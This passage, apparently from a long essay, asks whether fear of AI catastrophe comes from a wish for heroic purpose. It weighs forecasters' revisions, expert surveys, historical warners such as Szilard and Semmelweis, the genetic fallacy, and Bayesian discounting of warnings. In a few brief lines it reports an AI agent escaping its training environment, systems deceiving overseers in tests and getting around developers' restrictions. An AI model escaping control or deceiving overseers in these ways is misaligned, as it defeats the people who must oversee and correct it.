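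A critic could say that they accepted alarming evidence more readily than they would have accepted reassuring evidence. But other people changed their views too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI taking over within a year, though many sceptics were unpersuaded. Kokotajlo doesn't seem to have enjoyed being closer to right. He said that the new forecast left him afraid, sad and angry, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

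Most of these revisions followed evidence that other people could inspect, and they moved the dates both earlier and later. That counts against the persistence claim, at least for these forecasters' dates, but it is much weaker evidence about their belief in the danger. Kokotajlo could move his median by three years without changing how likely he thinks catastrophe is once the technology arrives, just as a Millerite could change the year of Christ's return without doubting that he would return. To test that belief, Kokotajlo would have to say in advance which results in AI safety research would lower his estimate of that likelihood, and by how much.

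Lifland's record also contains some evidence of social influence. He says that in 2021 he assumed people interested in AI safety were biased towards early dates, or had taken up the subject because they already expected them. In mid-2024 his own median moved from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. He may have learned from their arguments or drifted towards his friends' opinions. He published this admission in a list of his past errors, and few millenarian prophets have done anything similar.

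### Who expects a catastrophe?

If the belief came mainly from a wish for purpose, we would expect to find it mostly among people who work on preventing the danger. Severin Field's survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a sharp difference of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

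Field distinguishes experts who see AI as a tool that people can control from those who see it as an agent that may come to resist them. The first group knew less about AI safety, and Field suggests that this explains much of their scepticism. That may be right, but religious believers also tend to know their religion's vocabulary better than nonbelievers do. Someone who found the case for AI catastrophe silly would have little reason to learn what "instrumental convergence" means.

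Field asked the experts to read one of four short texts, three of which warned about dangerous technology and one of which was an ordinary magazine article about AI. Their opinions hardly changed. The survey was small, with 111 responses from 1,090 people invited. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

However, concern extended well beyond them. Field found that 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people overstated those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is reasonable but would be unusual for members of a doomsday movement.

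The 5% median from 2023 mentioned earlier comes from a much larger survey, in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of them were trying to make AI more capable, so the danger gave them no heroic role and made their own work look worse. A wish for purpose therefore doesn't explain their 5% median well. It could help explain why some people who work on reducing the danger say 50% or 90%, but greater knowledge of the arguments could also help explain those estimates.

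People inside the leading companies can see evidence that outsiders can't, including how unreleased models perform in tests. If many of the staff at one company were confident that its strongest model could be safely released, then came to doubt it after the tests, the results probably changed their minds, which would fit the side-effect claim. They would also have a financial reason to think the model safe, since the company would make more money by releasing it.

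But some of the staff might have worried about AI before they joined, which could make them quicker to see danger in an ambiguous test. They could also think a model is unsafe to release without expecting it to kill everyone. A company could learn more by recording what its staff expect before each round of tests, then checking whether those who joined for the salary or the science become as worried as those who joined to make AI safe.

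### Do they act as if they believe it?

In *Dreaming of the End of the World*, the philosopher Neil Levy suggests that many people who say they believe in a coming apocalypse are absorbed in a story and don't really believe it. In an Ipsos poll in May 2012, 8% of people worldwide said the world would end that December, but few of them seem to have lost sleep over it or taken out loans they expected never to repay. Levy suspects that some people find predictions of climate breakdown "more to be enjoyed than feared", and that the same is probably true of some who talk about AI doom.

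He judges by what people do. Nate Soares of MIRI told The Atlantic in 2025 that he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wasn't saving either, but one of his reasons was that he expected AI to have automated everything by then. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% by then. Yudkowsky accepted $100 from the economist Bryan Caplan in 2017 and agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

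A hundred dollars is a small stake, but giving up a pension could cost someone a lot if they turn out to be wrong. These people don't seem to be enjoying a story. But as Hendrycks's reason shows, their conduct is weaker evidence of belief in catastrophe, because someone who expected AI to make everyone rich might stop saving too.

Sincerity also doesn't distinguish people who fear an AI catastrophe from members of a millenarian movement. Charles Laughead lost his job over his belief in a flood that never came, and some of Jensen's followers went into debt to build shelters. Levy thinks only a tiny minority of people drawn to apocalyptic stories truly believe them without good evidence. He considers climate scientists true believers who have good evidence, and says it is probably too soon to judge the experts who predict an AI catastrophe.

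### Every doomsday prediction so far has failed

Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. The world did not end on any of the dates that have passed, so a sceptic may conclude that the next prediction will fail too.

One reply is that nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. If 1,000 planets like ours each had a 10% chance of extinction in a given century, historians on about 900 of them would report at the end of it that every such prediction had failed. Historians on 1,000 perfectly safe planets would report the same thing, so neither group could tell from the record whether their planet had been at risk.

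This is correct, but it applies to few of the failed predictions on the list. Jensen predicted a war that would kill a third of humanity, which would have left billions of people to confirm it, and most religious prophecies promise survivors of some kind. The reply removes one reason for thinking extinction unlikely without showing that it is likely.

A failed prediction is mostly evidence against the method that produced it. Joachim's date and the many others that people took from the Bible are therefore weak evidence against a prediction based on measurements of what AI systems can do. Of 17 climate projections published between 1970 and 2000, all showed warming and ten matched the amount that followed, although some sceptics dismissed worries about the climate as one more apocalyptic fantasy.

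Even someone who groups AI catastrophe with the 200 failed predictions doesn't have to ignore it. Laplace's rule, which Toby Ord used to estimate the chance of a decisive century, would give the next prediction a 1 in 202 chance of coming true. Raising that to 10% would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 22, which is demanding but far lower than the ratios in the millions that some calculations about the hinge of history require.

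AI research's own record is probably a better guide. A British government report in 1973 found that researchers were disappointed with what they had achieved since about 1950, and an expensive Japanese programme to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals. For decades, anyone who bet against the field's more ambitious predictions would usually have won. More recently, forecasters have also predicted too little progress. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050. By November 2026 he thought it might arrive before 2028.

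## Have people who gave accurate warnings also found purpose in them?

Predictions of the end of the world have all failed so far, but many warnings of smaller disasters have come true. Some of the people who gave these accurate warnings found great purpose in them, and one had expected since his school days to save his country. If finding purpose in a warning were a sign that it was false, most people who gave accurate warnings should have lacked that purpose.

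### Churchill and Szilard

Winston Churchill predicted at 16, when Adolf Hitler was a toddler, that he would one day have to save England, according to RealClearHistory's *Churchill's Walk With Destiny* (2021). In the 1930s, while out of office, he repeatedly warned Parliament that Germany was building an air force that would overtake Britain's. He became prime minister on 10 May 1940 and later wrote that he felt that evening as if "all my past life had been but a preparation for this hour". In the same passage, quoted in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *70 Years Ago Today* (2010), he calls his warnings "so terribly vindicated".

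He published those words in 1948, when he already knew how the war had ended. A biography extract on the Fox News website mentions similar remarks from about three years earlier, but those also came well after the event. Even the boyhood prediction comes from a schoolfriend who recalled it decades later. But if the friend remembered correctly, Churchill wanted the role long before he had a danger to respond to, which fits the selection claim.

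The wish for a heroic role may also have affected Churchill's judgement. He sometimes overestimated the strength of the German air force, as the inflation claim would predict. But Stanley Baldwin, who had contradicted him in Parliament, underestimated it, and admitted in May 1935 that he had been completely wrong about how fast it would grow. Churchill also did not see danger everywhere. In 1924, when he was chancellor of the exchequer and wanted to spend less on the navy, he wrote that there was not the slightest chance of war with Japan in his lifetime, but Japan attacked Britain's colonies in 1941.

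Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, also seems to have had his purpose before he had a warning to give. His deepest ambition "was somehow to save the world", according to *Moonshine*, a chapter from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In Berlin in 1932, an acquaintance called Otto Mandl told Szilard that people need danger and heroism, and that mankind could satisfy this need by trying to leave the Earth instead of destroying itself in wars. Szilard wasn't sure he agreed, but he answered that if he wanted to help save mankind in this way, he would go into nuclear physics, because only atomic energy could take people beyond the solar system.

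That year he also read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In September 1933 he read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed atomic power as moonshine. While crossing a London street, Szilard realised that an element could sustain a chain reaction if its atoms gave off two neutrons for each one they absorbed. Bernstein points out in *Leo Szilard* that this was five years before anyone discovered nuclear fission. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

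In 1934 a critic could have made a strong case against Leo Szilard. He had never worked in nuclear physics, he had got the idea of atomic bombs from a novel, and he wanted to save the world. He later called the chain reaction "a sort of obsession". He also wrongly suspected that beryllium could sustain a chain reaction, partly because other scientists had published an incorrect mass for helium.

But he had worked out what to look for, and experiments could show whether any element behaved that way. None of his candidates did, and in December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the patent was no longer worth keeping. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he withdrew the letter. He had nearly given up a correct idea because his experiments had failed to support it, the opposite of what the persistence claim would predict.

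Szilard's other fears were less reliable. He worried that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but its programme never came close. In Berlin in early 1933 he kept two packed suitcases in his room, and he took a train to Vienna one day before the Nazis began stopping passengers at the border. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he flew to Geneva to escape the nuclear war he expected, which didn't happen. He had the same temperament and sense of mission both times.

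### Semmelweis and the Vienna maternity clinics

Ignaz Semmelweis seems to have had his evidence before he had a mission. In 1846 he became an assistant physician at the General Hospital in Vienna, where doctors and medical students ran one maternity clinic and midwives ran another. Childbed fever killed far more women in the doctors' clinic. In March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died of an infection after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as the bodies of the women who had died. Semmelweis concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and in mid-May he made them wash their hands in chlorine.

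In *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) recalculated the deaths in the doctors' clinic from his records.

| Period | Conditions | Deaths among women admitted | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | Regular autopsies, no chlorine | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | Few autopsies, no chlorine | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
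| April 1847 | Semmelweis returns, no chlorine | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Chlorine from the middle of the month | 36 of 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Chlorine | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

Semmelweis had to explain why mortality in the second row fell before anyone had used chlorine. He said that another assistant, who rarely went to autopsies, had replaced him during those months. Deaths rose again when Semmelweis came back. This makes his theory more convincing, but it also means that he had infected patients himself, because he often dissected the women who had died. A man who only wanted to be a hero would probably have preferred a different explanation.

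Stang and his co-authors also checked whether the hospital could have produced the improvement by moving sick women to other wards, as it had sometimes done before. The clinic recorded 45 deaths in 1848. Stang and his co-authors consider this explanation unrealistic, because the hospital would have had to hide another 360 deaths to match the mortality of 1846.

Semmelweis used the language of mission in letters he wrote after publishing a book on the disease in 1861. Sinclair (1909) translates several of them in *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine*. In one, Semmelweis says that his "duty to humanity" requires him to explain his theory again. In another, he writes that the groans of dying women "drown the voice of my heart". These letters fit the side-effect claim, but he wrote them more than a decade after his 1847 discovery, so they show little about what he felt at the time.

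### Carson and Rowland

Rachel Carson, an American marine biologist, had collected evidence on pesticides for about ten years before she wrote *Silent Spring* (1962). In January 1958 a friend, Olga Owens Huckins, wrote to her that planes spraying the insecticide DDT had killed birds at a local sanctuary. Carson signed a contract for the book that May. Before it came out, she told her close friend Dorothy Freeman in a letter that, given what she knew, "there would be no future peace for me if I kept silent" (The Marginalian, *Technology, Wisdom, and the Difficult Art of Civilizational Self-Awareness*, 2017). Carson describes a duty that came from knowledge, and her ten years of collecting evidence support that account. Later research confirmed that DDT made some birds lay eggs with shells too thin to survive, though her warnings about human cancer remain harder to assess.

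Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina wanted to know what happened to chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, once they reached the atmosphere. They weren't looking for a danger, but their calculations suggested that the gases would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Rowland recalls in a Nobel Prize interview, *F. Sherwood Rowland*, that his first reaction was "we have made some big mistake in our calculation", because the result looked important. William MacAskill similarly advises anyone who seems to be among the most influential people in history to suspect a mistake.

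One night Rowland told his wife that the work was going well, but added, "It just means, I think, the end of the world." A blog post by the Environmental Defense Fund repeats the story and reports that no university chemistry department invited him to lecture for the next ten years. A trade magazine, Aerosol Age, speculated that he was a Soviet agent. According to UC Irvine's *How UCI saved the ozone layer*, governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty, by which time British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Rowland said afterwards that he had enjoyed the work because it was "very exciting science", so the reward he remembered was closer to curiosity than to heroism.

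### Warnings that failed

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were famines that decade, but not on that scale, and food production per person rose. Ehrlich helped found the campaign group Zero Population Growth and spent decades warning about overpopulation. This shows his commitment, but it is much weaker evidence that he found purpose in the work. In 2009 he and his wife Anne wrote that perhaps the book's worst flaw was that it was too optimistic. This looks like persistence, although he could reply that he had been wrong about the date and not about the limits of the planet.

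People also give false warnings without any obvious sense of mission. In 1976 US health officials expected an epidemic of swine flu after an outbreak at an army base. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the epidemic never came.

| | Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sense of mission | Churchill on Germany, Szilard on atomic bombs, Semmelweis, Carson | Szilard on a German bomb, probably Ehrlich |
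| Mainly curiosity or official duty | Rowland | US officials on swine flu |

There are examples of every combination of purpose and accuracy, so a sense of purpose doesn't show that a warning is false. But we can't learn how often purposeful people are right by counting these examples. Historians have written many books about Churchill, while few people remember the politicians who warned of wars that never came. We also know more about the feelings of people who proved right, because archivists keep their letters and publishers want their memoirs, so purpose may seem more common among them than it was.

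Some warnings look false because people acted on them and prevented the harm. Programmers spent years correcting software that would have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided that the programmers had exaggerated the problem.

### What Clarke and Eddy looked for

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both worked for the US National Security Council, wanted to find accurate warnings before the disaster. Clarke and Eddy, in *Warnings* (2017), start with cases in which an expert was right and others took too little notice, such as Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They call these experts Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth who could see the future but whom nobody believed. From the cases they developed a "Cassandra coefficient" with four parts, which Clarke explains in a video for Big Think:

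- the warner, who is a recognised expert, works from data, has usually never predicted a disaster before and feels personally responsible for raising the alarm
- the decision makers, who have other plans and may not understand the subject
- the danger, which may be complicated, enormous or unlike anything people remember
- the critics, who dismiss the warning without showing that the data are wrong

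Garber (2017) notes in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* that the book offers no formula for weighing its 24 factors, so users have to rely on judgement. Clarke adds another test in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, saying that genuine Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong.

Clarke counts a sense of personal responsibility in a warner's favour, while critics of people worried about AI count a very similar trait against them. To find out who is right, we need to know how common the trait is among people whose warnings were wrong. Suppose 1,000 experts each issue a warning and 50 are correct. If 90% of the accurate warners and 80% of the others feel personally responsible, then 805 people have the trait. Only 45 of them, or 5.6%, are right, which is barely more than the 5% of all warners who are right.

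Clarke and Eddy mention failed warnings, including Ehrlich's, but they built their criteria from successes. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who invests for a living, writes in *Book review* (2018) that thousands of competent people warn about particular companies, and that the correct warnings look much like the mistaken ones. The blogger concluded that the book's coefficient would have given fairly low priority to the warnings about Madoff, although they were right and the book itself uses them as an example. A reader of Clarke's article in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* argued that anyone who predicted an economic crash in every major city would be right about a few of them.

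Several of the factors also explain why people ignore a warning, which is separate from whether the warning is true. Abrasive people may be easier to ignore whether they are experts or cranks.

The historical cases don't fit the criteria very well either. Anyone who trusted the recognised expert in 1933 would have believed Rutherford over Szilard. Semmelweis's critics did attack his data, which one of them put down to chance. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) gives an example from AI research. The scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field got its name, had excellent credentials and expected rapid progress. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, was closer to the truth when he predicted in the 1960s that AI research would soon run into difficulties.

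A fairer test is how the criteria have performed since the book came out. Its second half covers seven possible disasters: pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroids, AI, insecure internet devices and gene editing. A pandemic began less than three years later, though many experts had been predicting one for decades. The warning about sea level looks wrong. Clarke was impressed by the climate scientist James Hansen, who had been right about global warming in the 1980s and later expected the sea to rise much faster than most of his colleagues did. Clarke told an audience at MIT that it could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres by 2075 would take an average rise of about 10 centimetres a year, and the sea is now rising by about half a centimetre a year.

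### Applying the criteria to AI

Clarke and Eddy present Eliezer Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra for AI. In an article for the news site GeekWire, they quote him as saying that "this is crunch time for the whole human species", and that a future intergalactic civilisation also depends on us. Those are higher stakes than Churchill claimed when he described walking with destiny. Clarke and Eddy don't endorse Yudkowsky's prediction, and leave readers to decide whether he is right.

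In 2017 the case for AI catastrophe did poorly on two of their criteria. Yudkowsky was self-taught, and he was reasoning about systems that nobody had built. By late 2026 it does better on both. Well-known researchers such as Paul Christiano share the worry, and AI Impacts' survey found that many published AI researchers take it seriously. There are also data, such as the escape of OpenAI's agent from its training environment in September. Incidents like this show that AI systems can get around their developers' restrictions, but not that a much more capable system would try to kill everyone or would succeed.

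Clarke's criterion is harder to apply to the critics. Marc Andreessen's talk of apocalypse cults is the sort of dismissal Clarke has in mind, but the Lawfare review of Yudkowsky's book named three specific questions on which the argument depends. The part of the criterion about decision makers has also become less relevant. Leaders usually ignore a Cassandra, but the heads of several leading AI companies agreed this year that the industry should slow down.

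Yudkowsky told Clarke and Eddy that by the time anyone knows when superintelligence will arrive, it will be too late to prepare. Similarly, when critics called Hansen's forecast unscientific, he said he would have to melt Greenland repeatedly to prove it by experiment. Both are right that we can't wait for complete evidence about some dangers. But a person giving a false warning could say the same thing, so the argument justifies investigating a warning early but doesn't justify believing it.

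Someone who used the coefficient today would probably give AI a higher score than in 2017. We can't infer from that score how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody has measured how often warnings with high scores come true. A researcher could start measuring this by collecting every warning that experts gave to the US Congress in a single year, such as 1988, when Hansen testified. People who didn't know the outcomes would score each warning, and the researcher would check which disasters happened.

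### Whether purpose helped or harmed

Purpose can help people be right by keeping them at work when nobody else is interested. The physicist Patrick Blackett told Szilard that he would have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England. Carson had breast cancer while she was finishing her book. Without a strong reason to continue, Szilard or Carson might have stopped. But the same persistence can keep someone campaigning for a mistaken idea, so it is useful only to people who also correct their errors.

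Semmelweis did correct his ideas at first. He tried changing the position in which women gave birth, and he asked a priest to stop ringing a bell as he passed through the ward to give the last rites, in case fear was making the women ill. Neither helped, and he dropped both ideas. In October 1847, doctors examined a patient with an infected tumour and then other women, almost all of whom fell ill and died. He realised that the infection could come from living patients as well as corpses, and told staff to wash between examinations.

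Semmelweis later became more rigid, insisting that decaying matter caused every case of childbed fever. Historians disagree about how much his character was to blame for his failure to persuade other doctors. According to *Ignaz Semmelweis*, an article about how his colleagues harassed him, he sulked and refused to publish. His friends then spread the theory for him, but left out that living patients could also be a source of infection.

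Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, are more sympathetic. They think Semmelweis kept quiet deliberately because he expected time to prove him right. They put more of the blame on an early report by one of his supporters in late 1847, when mortality with chlorine was still 3.0%. The report gave mortality before chlorine as 5.6% instead of the correct 7.8%, apparently because a table listed 912 births in February 1847 instead of 312. The smaller gap made it easier for sceptics to attribute the improvement to chance.

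By the end of 1848, mortality in the doctors' clinic had fallen to 1.3%, the same as in the midwives' clinic. Semmelweis didn't publish that result until 1861. When other doctors still resisted, he wrote letters accusing a professor in Vienna of taking part in a "massacre" and promising to attack anyone who spread errors about the disease. Sinclair found "nothing that is new" about childbed fever in these letters. Semmelweis's anger didn't make his theory less accurate, but his delay in publishing may have led to deaths. He calculated that at least 1,924 women died of avoidable infections in the Vienna maternity hospital between 1849 and 1858. Throughout those years, he had figures that might have persuaded the hospital's doctors to wash their hands.

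## Does a motive for holding a belief give us reason to doubt it?

Semmelweis's clinic records show how many women died before and after he introduced chlorine, so we can judge whether it saved lives without knowing his motives. Ignoring the records and rejecting his theory because he was an angry man with a mission would be an example of the genetic fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, defines this as advocating a conclusion based solely on its origin. A critic who argues that AI can't be dangerous because the people who fear it want to be heroes commits the same fallacy.

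The writer C.S. Lewis complained in the 1940s that people often assume an opponent is wrong and go straight to explaining how he became so silly. He called this Bulverism, after an imaginary man named Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage, which Worldview Bulletin reprints, the five-year-old Bulver hears his father say, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never has to refute anybody.

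Lewis didn't object to asking why people make mistakes once someone had found the mistake. In an extract on Futility Closet (2023), he says that you have to work through a sum yourself to learn whether it is correct. He also noticed that Bulverists exempt themselves. They try to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons", a remark quoted in a reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). An accelerationist who attributes other people's fear of AI to a craving for heroism, but his own optimism to the facts, is a Bulverist, and so is a campaigner who attributes all optimism about AI to money.

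### When origins matter

Lewis's advice works well for sums because anyone can check them. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers harder cases in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). German scientists in the Nazi period were among the first to link smoking to cancer, and the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against smoking bans. The argument was bad because the other evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming. But if a friend told you that the CIA was tapping his phone, and you then learned that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you would rightly stop taking the claim seriously, because his conviction was your only evidence. The evidence for AI catastrophe is much better than the friend's but much weaker than the evidence about smoking, so the origins of the belief may matter somewhat.

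Philosophers call an argument against a belief based on where it came from a debunking argument. The standard version is that we should abandon a belief if some process would have made us hold it whether or not it was true. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, a psychological study, gives the example of a virus that makes people believe sunlight is extremely dangerous. If you learned that you had caught it, you should stop trusting your fear of the sun, but you shouldn't conclude that sunlight is harmless. You would have to ask someone who wasn't infected whether it was dangerous.

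A wish for purpose would be like this virus if it made people believe in AI catastrophe regardless of the evidence. A weaker wish might only raise their estimates of the risk a little, which would call for a smaller correction.

Almost everyone's beliefs have some causes unrelated to whether they are true. In 1961 the philosopher G.A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later realised that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition and those whose truth depends on the facts, while Harvard graduates tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction sound.

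Roger White argued in 2010 that discovering an irrelevant influence on your belief is worrying only because it reveals disagreement. If equally intelligent people reject your view, you have a reason for doubt, whether or not they all went to the same university. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that people who learned that a dictator had brainwashed them would have good reason to worry even if nobody disagreed with them.

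Vavova thinks that people should become less confident when they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which you read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill old people. The experimenters then email to say that they used subliminal cues to make half the participants misread the data, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't conclude that you were in the other half because the data seemed convincing, since your reading of the data is what is in doubt. The experimenters might in theory have been manipulated too, but they have no evidence that they were, so they don't need to become less confident.

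A person who is told that they might believe in AI catastrophe because it gives them a sense of purpose is in the experimenters' position, since almost any belief might have a hidden motive. To put them in the participant's position, a critic needs evidence that the wish for purpose distorts estimates like theirs.

In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip sets a lower bar for doubt. One of his examples is a billionaire who has been convinced by sophisticated arguments that income tax is theft. Worsnip thinks the convenience of the belief is itself some evidence of bias, because motivated reasoning is common and would produce just this belief in a billionaire. He answers White in the same way, arguing that both sides may have gone wrong when their opinions follow their interests, whereas perhaps only one side has when opinions differ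 at random.

Severin Field's survey found something like this pattern, with safety researchers much more worried about catastrophe than people in industry. By Worsnip's reasoning, both groups should be slightly less confident in their views, unless the pattern exists only because people chose jobs that suited their opinions.

Worsnip also warns that going over the arguments again may not help. People don't notice their own motivated reasoning, so a second look may be as biased as the first. This is a fair criticism of Lewis, whose advice assumes that we can check our own reasoning honestly.

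Belief in AI catastrophe is less clearly convenient than the billionaire's belief that taxation is unjust. He would benefit if taxation were unjust, and believing that it is can also make him feel better about himself. A safety researcher's sense of importance comes with a good deal of dread.

### Checking an argument or trusting a witness

A speaker's motives matter most when we have to take their word for something. In Yudkowsky's *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Arthur hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and judges it 90% probable. He gives only 10% to an equally surprising claim from a teenage delinquent who has psychotic episodes. That is reasonable, because neither speaker has given him any other evidence. But when a speaker offers a detailed argument with references, the more of it Arthur can check, the less he needs to know about the speaker.

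Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), using the example of the chemist August Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Experiments have since confirmed the structure so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Yudkowsky says that if technical arguments exist, we should consider them before anyone's flawed motives. This is a good rule, even though he has an interest in it because critics have often discussed his own motives.

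Readers can check parts of the case for AI catastrophe, such as whether companies are training AI to carry out long projects and whether existing systems have deceived their overseers in tests. They can't check MIRI's figure of more than 90% in the same way, because it also depends on the judgement of MIRI's research leaders about systems nobody has built. When employees of AI companies describe unreleased models, outsiders have to rely almost entirely on their word.

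Even an argument that readers can check may leave something out. The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be highly confident of a fast take-off, in which AI improves very suddenly, because supporters hadn't yet dealt with many possible objections. Some people changed their minds when others later published those objections. A careful reader in 2005 might have found no mistake in any published step and still have been too confident.

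### How much to discount a warning

Suppose a specialist has seen confidential tests of a new AI system and warns us that it is dangerous. Before the warning, we thought there was a 5% chance that the system was dangerous. We think such a specialist would raise the alarm 80% of the time when a system is dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't.

In 2,000 such cases, 100 systems would be dangerous and 1,900 safe. The specialist would give 80 correct warnings and 190 false ones, so a warning would have about a 30% chance (80/270) of being correct. The likelihood ratio is 80%/10%, or 8.

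Suppose the specialist longs to be the person who saved everyone, and that this changes the two rates to 85% and 50%. The specialist would then give 85 correct warnings and 950 false ones. The likelihood ratio would fall to 1.7, and a warning would have only about an 8% chance of being correct.

The warning is now weak evidence of danger, but not evidence of safety. If the specialist raised the alarm equally often with or without danger, we would ignore the warning and stay at 5%. We should go below 5% only if the specialist was *more* likely to raise the alarm when there was no danger. Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that methods this bad are rare. Even a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right about half the time.

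Nobody knows the real rates for people who warn about AI, and the result depends heavily on the 50%. The rates remain 80% and 10% if the specialist took up the subject out of a wish for purpose but judges the tests as well as anyone else (the selection claim), or if the sense of purpose came after the belief (the side-effect claim). A critic can justify a discount only by showing that purpose inflates people's estimates or keeps them warning after the evidence has become reassuring.

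We can treat reassurance from people who build AI in the same way, since they may have both money and a sense of mission at stake. Suppose they call a system safe in 98% of the cases where it is safe and in 70% of the cases where it is dangerous, and warn in the rest. The table compares them with the two kinds of specialist, starting from 5% each time.

| Who says what | How often, if there is danger | How often, if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
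|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested specialist warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 30% |
| Specialist who wants purpose warns | 85% | 50% | 1.7 | 8% |
| Disinterested specialist reassures | 20% | 90% | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| Builder reassures | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 3.6% |
| Builder warns | 30% | 2% | 15 | 44% |

The builders' reassurance lowers the chance of danger only slightly, so discounting it moves us back up towards 5% but not above it. Their warning is stronger evidence than the disinterested specialist's, because in this example they rarely warn about safe systems. However, if the commercial incentives Andrew Ng described led them to warn about 20% of safe systems instead of 2%, their warning would raise the chance of danger only to about 7%.

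*Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how often people can reasonably hold on to a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree. Most people think they are less biased than others, so they may discount only their opponents' claims. Someone who treats AI builders' claims as weaker evidence because of their motives should be ready to do the same with campaigners' claims.

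### Warnings that cost the speaker something

People often trust a warning more if the speaker loses money or standing by giving it. Klement describes a politician who supports gun control although it costs her campaign contributions. We might admire her courage, he says, but it doesn't show that she is right.

Having a lot to lose by speaking out does help to rule out lying. Suppose the disinterested specialist gives false warnings in 10% of safe cases, lying in 4% and making an honest mistake in 6%. If the specialist would lose a job by speaking out, and this deters all the lies but none of the honest warnings, the likelihood ratio rises from 8 to about 13, and the chance of danger after a warning rises from 30% to 41%. The honest mistakes remain, even when the person making them loses as much as Charles Laughead did.

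The purpose motive is supposed to affect sincere people, so a person's willingness to make sacrifices to warn others does little to rule it out. The sacrifice may even be part of the attraction, as it seemed to be in Molinario and colleagues' research on peaceful but demanding actions. A researcher who gives up a high salary may gain the respect of people whose opinion matters more to her.

### Several witnesses

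If three disinterested specialists reached their conclusions independently and all warned us, we could multiply their likelihood ratios to get 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, which would raise a probability of 5% to 96%. If two of them were only repeating the first, the combined ratio would still be 8.

Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Imagine three specialists who belong to the same social circle. In 40% of cases, whether or not there is danger, a wave of alarm sweeps through the circle and all three give a warning. In the other 60%, they judge independently, with the original rates of 80% and 10%. If all three warn us, the likelihood ratio is

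(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8³) / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1³) ≈ 1.8,

and the chance of danger rises only to about 8%. But if two warn us and the third disagrees, we know that no wave of alarm has occurred. The ratio is then about 14, and the chance of danger rises to 43%. In this example, two warnings and a dissent are much stronger evidence than three warnings.

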